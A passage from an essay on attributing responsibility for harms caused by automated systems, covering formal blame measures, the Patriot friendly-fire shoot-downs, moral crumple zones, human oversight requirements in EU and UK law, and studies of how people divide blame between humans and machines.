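In the pavement case, the robot's turn, the supervisor's inaction and the presence of the seated person each have a degree of 1, so this measure, like the NESS test for causes, does not distinguish the supervisor from the victim. The measure is more informative when there are backups. Suppose a pedestrian is safe because any one of three safeguards would stop the car. Each safeguard then has a degree of 1/3 for the pedestrian's safety. If the company removes two of them, the third has a degree of 1, and a single lapse is enough to cause a death. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure this way to check how well a system tolerates faults, and such a check would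 have been useful for Uber's test cars in 2018.

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the relevant facts. Chockler and Halpern base the degree of blame on what the person believed before acting. They average the person's degree of responsibility across every situation the person thought possible, weighting each by its probability. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, one with live bullets and nine with blanks, and nobody knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

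### Comparing an act with its alternatives

Chockler and Halpern say that their measures leave out what else a person could have done, which matters morally. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) make these alternatives central to their definition, which needs two inputs. The first is a set of causal models, each paired with particular background facts, and a probability for each pair. The second is a utility function, which scores every complete outcome by how much the person choosing wants it.

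The calculation compares the act *a* with an alternative *a′*. It begins with how much more likely *a* made the bad outcome:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a′*))

It then reduces this figure if the alternative would have cost more:

Blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* = δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

Here *c* is the expected cost of an act, derived from the utility function. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value obtained for any alternative.

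The discount deals with cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. His inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him, and the discount can bring his degree of blame close to zero.

A degree of blame always applies to a particular outcome. Suppose that six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them but cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 20 per cent. Someone who doesn't pull the lever has a degree of blame of 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring costs, 0.8 for the sixth.

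#### The robot's score

In the robot's own model, the probability of injury to a seated person is zero whether the robot swerves or brakes, so the robot's degree of blameworthiness for that injury is zero.

If the model includes seated people and gives a 5 per cent chance that one is by the wall, swerving has a 5 per cent chance of causing the injury and braking has none, a difference of 0.05. With the costs from the earlier table, braking also has the lower expected cost, at 20 compared with 51.9 for swerving, so there is no discount and the degree of blameworthiness is 0.05.

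That result includes the injury in the costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever does the calculation decide, within limits, which consequences count as costs, and the injury could arguably be left out because δ already reflects it. Braking then costs 20, for hitting the dog, and swerving costs 2. The discount multiplies the degree by (*N* − 18)/*N*, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.041 if *N* is 100.

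The calculation uses only what was known before the robot moved, so the robots in Leeds and York get the same score.

### Whose knowledge counts

Nearly everything in this result depends on the probability of 5 per cent, and somebody has to decide whose probability to use.

| Whose knowledge | Chance that swerving injures someone | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's | 0% | 0 |
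| An engineer who never thought of seated people | 0% | 0 |
| An engineer who had watched a busy pavement | 5% | 0.05 |
| Anyone after the accident | 100% | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern give a similar example, in which a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about this side effect, so no situation the doctor considered possible includes it, and the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the side effect is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is based on what the doctor would then have known. Legal theorists have used three standards: what people knew, what they should have known, and what they knew afterwards.

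Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the person's own beliefs are sometimes the wrong ones to use. A drunk driver, for example, may sincerely think an accident is unlikely. But their definition accepts any set of probabilities without specifying which is right. A court that used it would still have to decide what a reasonable developer would have known, which is the hard part of most negligence cases.

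If the formula used the robot's own beliefs, leaving things out of its model would lower its blameworthiness score. A developer could reduce it to zero for any kind of injury by deleting from the model the category of person who might suffer it. A robot that used the formula to avoid blame would have no reason to avoid the person by the wall.

The degree of blame also depends on whose act we are judging. The developer's act was to release the robot without testing it on a seated person. Suppose that its robots swerve towards a wall 20 times a year, each time with a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone, and that a test would have led the engineers to remove the danger. The chance of at least one such injury in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The developer's degree of blameworthiness for that outcome is therefore about 0.64, with almost no discount because the test would have cost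 little. The figure for the injury to this particular person on this particular afternoon would be tiny. The formula works with either description of the outcome, but the earlier argument about foreseeing kinds of harm is a reason to prefer the broader one.

Calculated degrees of blame do not always rank people as we might expect. In the variation where the robot recognised the seated person and accepted a two per cent chance of contact, the degree is 0.02. The degree for an engineer who should have known about the risk but did not is higher, at 0.05, although many people would be harsher on a company that accepted the risk knowingly.

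### Harms that nobody could have prevented alone

Comparing an act with its alternatives gives strange results when several people cause a harm together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. If each had good reason to think the others would overfish anyway, each has a very low degree of blameworthiness, because holding back would probably have changed nothing. Yet the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the details to further research.

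Beckers considers this a serious fault, because it means that nobody is responsible for the prisoner's death if every member of a well-trained firing squad with live bullets is certain that the others will shoot. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept such a zero in a different example, but point out that we can rarely be certain what others would have done. This does not help much, since a marksman who is 99 per cent sure that the others will kill the prisoner still has a degree of only 0.01.

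To solve this, Beckers adds a second test. People should first make the bad outcome as unlikely as they can. If several acts make it equally unlikely, they should choose one that is least likely to make them a cause of it. Each marksman fails the second test by shooting. The order matters because someone who cared only about not being a cause could make the bad outcome more likely. In one of his examples, an assassin flips a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60 to 100 per cent but lowers the chance that his own choice will cause it from 60 to 40 per cent.

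#### Responsibility for the gap

Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov take another approach in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, calling someone responsible for a harm only if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Their example is a river in which 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. If factory A dumps 20 kilograms and factory B dumps 10, only A is responsible, because only A could have saved the fish by itself. If each dumps 10 kilograms, both are responsible, because either could have kept the total below 15.

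Now suppose each factory has 20 kilograms and both decide at the same moment. Neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other may dump its load. If both dump, the fish die and nobody is responsible in this sense. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. It comes from how a group makes decisions, and they distinguish it from the gap Matthias describes, which comes from the nature of machines.

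The gap gets smaller if the factories decide in turn. Suppose A goes first and B sees what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, since B could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish will die whatever B does, and A could not have guaranteed their survival either, so neither factory is responsible for their deaths. But A could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if the fish died, by holding back and leaving the decision to B. Jiang and Naumov say that A therefore has second-order responsibility, responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. They compare this to priority rules at road junctions, which fix the order in which drivers decide and so make clear who was responsible for a crash.

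With a third factory, second-order responsibility can also leave a gap, which third-order responsibility closes. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in turn, and some acceptable combination of actions was open to them, then somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*.

Finding out whether a lower order is enough is much harder. For order *d*, the question has the form "for every choice, is there a choice such that for every choice...", with 2*d* + 1 alternating steps, and it is as hard as any question of that form. Computer scientists know of no fast method for such problems. This hardly matters for an accident with five parties who each made one yes-or-no decision, since there are only 32 combinations to check, but with 40 AI agents there are about a trillion.

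The measures disagree even about two factories. Suppose that A goes first, both dump 20 kilograms, and A had expected an even chance that B would dump whatever A did. Ignoring costs, the results are as follows, where α is the weight that Beckers gives to being a cause:

| Measure | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | 0.5 | 0 |
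| Responsibility (Beckers) | 0.5 + α | α |
| Higher-order responsibility (Jiang and Naumov) | Second order | None |

Factory B saw that the river was already poisoned and added another 20 kilograms. Two of the four measures assign it no blame, which seems too lenient if we are asking what B deserves. They are more useful for designing a procedure than for judging the people in it. A company that wants somebody to be answerable for each robot can use Jiang and Naumov's result as a reason to have the developer, the deployer and the supervisor sign off in a fixed order, each seeing the previous decision. The result assumes that each knows what factory B knew, so it does not cover a deployer who is unaware that the robot has never met a seated person.

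*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds degrees of responsibility to a formal logic for groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results. It also examines how the agents should act if they know how responsibility will be assigned.

### Measuring intention in a learned policy

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action been unable to affect it. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. He would not have planted it if it could not affect Rufus, but he would still have planted it if it could not affect Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella. By this test, the delivery robot did not intend to injure anyone, because it would have swerved around the dog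 even if swerving could not have injured anyone.

To apply the test, we have to know the goals of the person or machine. This is easy for a robot with a table of costs, but a learned policy contains no such table. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks at what the policy does. It describes the surroundings as a set of states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For each moment before a collision, a program calculates three probabilities of a collision: the lowest and highest that any reasonable policy could produce, and that of the policy under investigation.

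The gap between the highest and the lowest is the "scope of agency", which shows how much the machine's choices mattered. The "intention-quotient" shows where the policy lies within that gap:

Intention-quotient = (*p* − *p*min) / (*p*max − *p*min)

If the safest policy has a 10 per cent chance of a collision, the most dangerous has 90 per cent and the machine's own policy has 70 per cent, the scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. When the scope is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

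They tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. In the accident itself, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope only 0.18, since on that road even a careful car could have done little. The program then generated similar scenarios in which it changed how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. It repeated this for three different driving policies, stopping when it had enough evidence or reached 100 scenarios:

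| Policy | Scenarios | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

An investigator could learn a lot from this. A single accident on ice reveals little about a driving policy, but a policy that keeps choosing actions that make a collision likely, even on a dry road with a clear view, is faulty. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the method as a way to help determine responsibility after a system has caused unintended harm.

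However, a high quotient does not distinguish malice from ignorance. Suppose an investigator applies the method to the delivery robot, using a description of the street that includes the seated person. Braking would certainly have avoided the injury and swerving certainly caused it, so the scope and the quotient at that moment are both 1. A robot that was trying to hit someone would get the same score, but this robot's model contained nobody to hit. The investigator could discover the difference by rerunning the scenario with the person standing, because the robot avoids standing people, but would first have to think of changing the person's posture.

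Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal what the machine believes, and claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention. The method also requires an accurate description of everything relevant in the surroundings and a policy in a form that their program can analyse, so a large neural network would first need to be translated. Even a clear result would concern the policy, and would not show that anybody at the company wanted a collision.

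### Who chooses the inputs

Small choices in a causal model can change the calculated degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both children have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose stone hit the bottle, Suzy has 1 and Billy has 0. If the modeller then rules out Billy missing, because his aim is perfect, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2.

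In a lawsuit, each side would bring its own causal model. The developer's expert might include the dog, the robot and the supervisor but leave out the test plan, so that nothing the developer did would appear as a cause. The claimant's expert would include it. Writing the models down at least shows where the two sides disagree, and a judge may find it easier to decide whether the test plan belongs in the model than to compare two general accounts of the accident.

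Better records solve part of the problem. In Du and Chen's system, each machine signs its messages so that investigators can check who sent which command and when. If some records are missing, the system gives a range instead of a single degree. It separates causing a harm from being culpable, and finds a party culpable only if that party broke a duty listed beforehand. If nobody listed a duty to test robots on seated people, the system cannot find that anyone broke it. It also cannot detect influence outside the recorded messages. Du and Chen intend the results to inform human and legal judgement, not to replace it.

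Some kinds of responsibility do not fit these measures. Beckers mentions a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, even things the captain did not cause. He also treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame, which also depends on how good or bad the outcome was and how burdensome it would have been to avoid.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's discount takes some account of those costs, but it can reduce the blame for acting on a bad motive. Suppose that two engineers each know that a robot may injure seated people, and both approve its release. One would have lost a large bonus by delaying it, while the other had nothing to lose. If the lost bonus counts as a cost, delay would have cost the first engineer more, so that engineer gets a larger discount and a lower degree of blameworthiness. Most people would say that endangering strangers for a bonus is worse.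 We can avoid this result by not counting the bonus as a cost, but that requires a moral judgement about the engineer before we calculate anything.

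## Who answers when a human is supposed to be watching?

The delivery robot's supervisor had a stop button, so the company could say that a human was in charge the whole time. The supervisor had the authority to stop the robot, but whether it is fair to blame them for not doing so depends on how the company divided the work between human and machine, and on what a person at that desk could find out and do in three seconds.

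### Four ways to divide authority

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Four arrangements are enough to show how the human's position changes. Two of the examples below come from the Patriot, an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it.

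| Arrangement | If the human does nothing | What the human has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Nothing happens | Judge whether the advice is right | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The machine acts | Notice a mistake and object in time | Patriot in automatic mode, the delivery robot |
| The machine acts and calls for help | The machine uses its fallback, if it has one | Work out what is happening and take over | An airliner's autopilot |
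| The machine acts alone | The machine acts | Decide beforehand whether and where to use it | A driverless taxi |

A robot that only advised would need approval before leaving its path, so it would have to travel slowly enough to stop for any dog. The supervisor could then take as long as they liked, but their decision would depend on what the screen showed. A camera picture would show a person sitting by the wall, but a diagram of the robot's model would show a bag, and a supervisor who saw only the diagram would probably approve the swerve.

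With a veto, the supervisor has to spot the danger without any prompt. Suppose they look at each of the eight screens for two seconds in turn, so a full round takes 16 seconds. The chance that they look at the right screen during a given three seconds is 5 in 16, or about 31 per cent. If they also need a second and a half to understand the picture and press the button, the chance of stopping the robot falls to about 22 per cent. This assumes they never blink, talk or deal with another robot.

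Having the machine call for help would solve the problem of attention, but only when the machine detects that it needs help. The delivery robot's model contained only a dog and a bag, so nothing in it triggered a call. A machine with an incomplete model is therefore least likely to call in the cases where a human would be most useful.

If no human is supervising the machine, any blame has to rest on earlier decisions about testing and deployment.

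### How well people supervise

In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether people notice the failures of a machine that usually works. Their volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, steering it and managing its fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when it kept changing. They caught nearly all of them when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

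This is automation complacency. Supervisors are more likely to miss a failure when robots perform consistently and when they have other tasks to do, but a company wants consistent robots and saves money by giving each supervisor several tasks. Better training may not be enough to prevent complacency. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares aircraft designs and concludes that the way a system presents information can lead even highly trained pilots to rely on it too much.

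Drivers also need more time to take over than the physical movement suggests. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car to take back control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6. When they had been reading a magazine, the median rose to about 6 seconds. Drivers react faster in an emergency, so these are not the shortest possible times. But a system designed to give drivers only the median time would leave half of them without enough.

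More time does not help a person who cannot understand the situation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which needs a speed reading, returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, stalling the aircraft. Elish writes that the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet 77 seconds after the handover, and that recovery was theoretically easy. The nose later rose so steeply that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the stall warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

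The two junior pilots had flown mainly Airbus aircraft, in which pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. Elish cites research showing that skills decline when automation takes over. A supervisor who steps in only once a month may therefore be out of practice when needed.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and, indirectly, of the people who designed and sold it.

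Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge they had to infer it from was misleading. One newspaper headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". As Elish points out, people who say "human error" usually mean the operator's error, although humans also designed the control room.

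Official inquiries can also focus on the people operating a system and overlook the company that built it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. An engineer at RCA, which built the ship's combat system, had argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, the crew had to calculate the change from successive readings during combat. The Pentagon's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

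Elish does not think a moral crumple zone forms after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the error to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator is more visible than the design.

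A careless operator can abuse the idea of a moral crumple zone by claiming to be one. The supervisor in Tempe could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching the road, so it is reasonable to blame her as well as Uber, which relied on one person's attention. A moral crumple zone exists only if the operator receives more blame than their control and knowledge justify, so we have to establish what they could have done.

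### The Tornado and the Patriot

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The inquiry findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) let readers compare the battery crew's authority with what they could check.

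The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been better.

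The Tornado did not reply to the challenge because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The computer could classify an object as a missile but apparently could not adequately allow for a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter.

The battery crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and had about a minute to decide. They could not do much to check it:

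- They sent an encrypted IFF challenge and got no reply. They could not use the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
- They could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery.
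- They could have waited. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

The crew had formal authority not to fire but hardly any independent information on which to base a refusal, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system whose judgement they were supposed to check.

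The crews also did not know how often the system's classifications were wrong. Tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this information never reached operator training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would have produced about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. In fact, two of the 11 American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. A crew who knew this might have treated the symbol on their screen as strong evidence rather than fact.

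#### Who took the blame

Officially, the battery crew did not become a moral crumple zone. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. In Britain, the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that a coroner later called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticised the crew's training and the decision to place the battery so close to a busy flight path.

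The result was nearly the opposite of what Elish describes. Clearing the crew was fair, but the inquiry left the two airmen's families with a list of eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the missing codes. Somebody had been in charge of each of these, yet the published summary does not name anyone who should answer for them.

Her idea fits the second shoot-down better. After losing the Tornado, commanders kept the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that a human could check again before anything fired. About a week later, radar interference created a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as its launcher was ready. A battery fired,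 and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and showed hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer had more control than those who shot down the Tornado, because he gave the order that led to the launch. But he did not understand what the order would do, and the people who had combined automatic mode with a standby switch had made that mistake easy to make.

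The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shoot-downs was worried about the operators' "lack of vigilance". The researchers traced the problem to earlier decisions by designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders. Ding likewise blames the development process, in which the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, did not have users test the system until it was too late to change the basic design. He doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time to overrule the computer and little information to go on.

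### Meaningful human control

Because a person at the controls can have very little control, the presence of a human is a poor test of whether a machine is under human control. In debates about autonomous weapons, people began to demand "meaningful human control" instead, often without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it.

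The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Everyone at the robot company had a reason not to injure people on the pavement. The robot did not respond to that reason when the person was sitting down, so it failed the condition even though its supervisor had a stop button. The Patriot also failed it by shooting down friendly aircraft, which no commander wanted.

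Under the tracing condition, people must be able to trace the system's actions to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. In the Patriot case, the people who had tested the system knew that it misclassified aircraft, but the people who fired it did not. If one of the testers had also had the power to keep the battery out of service, its actions could have been traced to that person.

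Neither condition requires somebody to be watching. A driverless train on a closed track could meet both with an empty control room if it reliably stops for obstacles and an engineer who understands its limits approved it. The conditions improve on rules that require a human in the loop, because a company cannot meet them just by hiring someone to watch.

The tracking condition is too strict if a single failure breaks it. Every model is incomplete, so every machine will sometimes fail to respond to a fact that matters, and no machine would be under meaningful human control. It makes more sense to treat control as a matter of degree, according to how often and how seriously the machine departs from people's reasons. People's reasons also conflict. The robot company wants both fast deliveries and safe pavements, and a robot that perfectly tracked the desire for speed would be dangerous.

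The tracing condition is also easy to meet on paper. A company could give an employee a day's training, have them sign a form saying they understand the robot, and then hold them responsible after an accident. That would create the moral crumple zone that the condition should prevent. To avoid this, the employee has to actually understand the robot and have enough power to act on what they know.

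### Laws that require an overseer

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developer and deployer. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

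These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Act does not cover military systems like the Patriot, and it leaves cars largely to vehicle legislation.

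Article 14 reflects the psychological evidence better than simply requiring a human in the loop would. Its weakness is that a developer can explain only the limits it knows about. The maker of the delivery robot could comply conscientiously and supply a manual and a stop button, yet not mention seated people because it didn't know about that limit.

#### Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveys 40 such policies and objects to the whole approach. He argues that the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let both vendors and government agencies escape accountability. A vendor can say that its product only makes recommendations, and the agency can say that one of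 its officials made the decision.

A supporter of oversight could reply that Green's evidence comes from overseers in bad conditions. He says they often have tight schedules and many cases to review, as Hindi reports in *Green* (2025). A doctor with an hour to examine a scan is in a much better position than a supervisor with eight screens. The Defense Science Board took this view of the Patriot, recommending more human control along with new displays, software and training. The Army did change its training and began teaching operators how to question the computer's classifications. Yet Hawley, who had seen those reforms, wrote in 2017 that training times were still too short, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

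Another reply is that an overseer can be useful even if they miss most mistakes. If the delivery robot's supervisor stops one of five swerves that would each have injured someone, there is one fewer injury. That is a good reason to employ a supervisor, but it doesn't justify releasing a robot that would be too dangerous without one, or blaming the supervisor for the other four injuries.

Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the agency's case. Under this proposal, the robot company would have to test its supervisors as well as its robots. It could stage a hundred dangerous swerves without warning the supervisors and count how many they stop in time. If they stopped 22, the number expected from the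 earlier arithmetic, the company could hardly call the stop button a safeguard.

### A law that excuses the person in the driving seat

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by contrast, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate driving intervention", as Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains.

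The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control a self-driving car but is not controlling it. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, this person is generally not guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as jumping a red light. They remain responsible for their own condition and qualifications, so they must be sober even when the car is driving. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the company behind the system, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives. Vehicles that need no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee them.

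The immunity ends if the car makes a valid request for the user to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. The user is then responsible whether or not they have taken the wheel. Under the Act, a user who takes over too late to prevent a crash that results from something the car did earlier keeps the immunity, as long as they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

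Elish notes that in aviation, by contrast, American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. The British rule is fairer to the human because responsibility passes to whoever has control. It also gives the company a reason to make its requests clear and early.

No driver can rely on the immunity yet. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the sections on users-in-charge did not come into force then, and the government is still writing the rules for authorising cars. Parliament has to approve the safety standard, which the current draft sets at the level of a "careful and competent human driver". In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK expects the remaining consultation around the turn of the year. Restrictions on advertising cars as "self-driving" take effect first, on 7 January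 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). Wider use of approved vehicles is expected from 2027 onwards, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Much will depend on how long the handover lasts. Ten seconds would have been enough for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, but not for the one who needed 26. A car can protect slow drivers by stopping safely when nobody responds. That does not help when a hazard is missing from the car's model, because the car will not issue a takeover request. In that case, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity and the company has to answer for what the car did.

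## How do people divide blame between human and machine?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will excuse a user-in-charge for most of what a self-driving car does, but people who hear about a crash may be less forgiving. Psychologists study these reactions by giving people short invented stories about an accident and asking how much each party is to blame. They vary details between readers, such as whether a human or a machine is driving, to see which ones change the answers.

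### When driver and car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, describe five such experiments. In the first, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch the main one and correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver keeps going towards a pedestrian, the second driver fails to step in, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the averages for the two questions combined:

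| Main driver and second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human, watched by machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, watched by human | 57 | 73 |
| Human, watched by human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine, watched by machine | 68 | 69 |

In the mixed pairs, the human got a much higher blame rating than the machine, whichever of them was driving. The main reason is that participants blamed a machine less when there was also a human to blame. When the only mistake was one driver swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed, the ratings were nearly equal, at 84 for a machine and 87 for a human.

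The pavement case resembles the story in which a machine drives and a human watches, so the public would probably blame the supervisor more than the robot, though how much more is uncertain. On a 100-point scale, the gap in blame between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two experiments and 11 when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article. It fell below 3 when YouGov showed such articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be biased towards absolving carmakers when driver and car both err. So small a gap is weak support for that, although the human was blamed more in 33 of 40 demographic groups.

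Other researchers have found no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. This may be because nobody in these stories had the job of supervising the machine, but supervision is unlikely to explain every conflict between studies. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the systems more than the humans.

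### Drivers who could not have stopped in time

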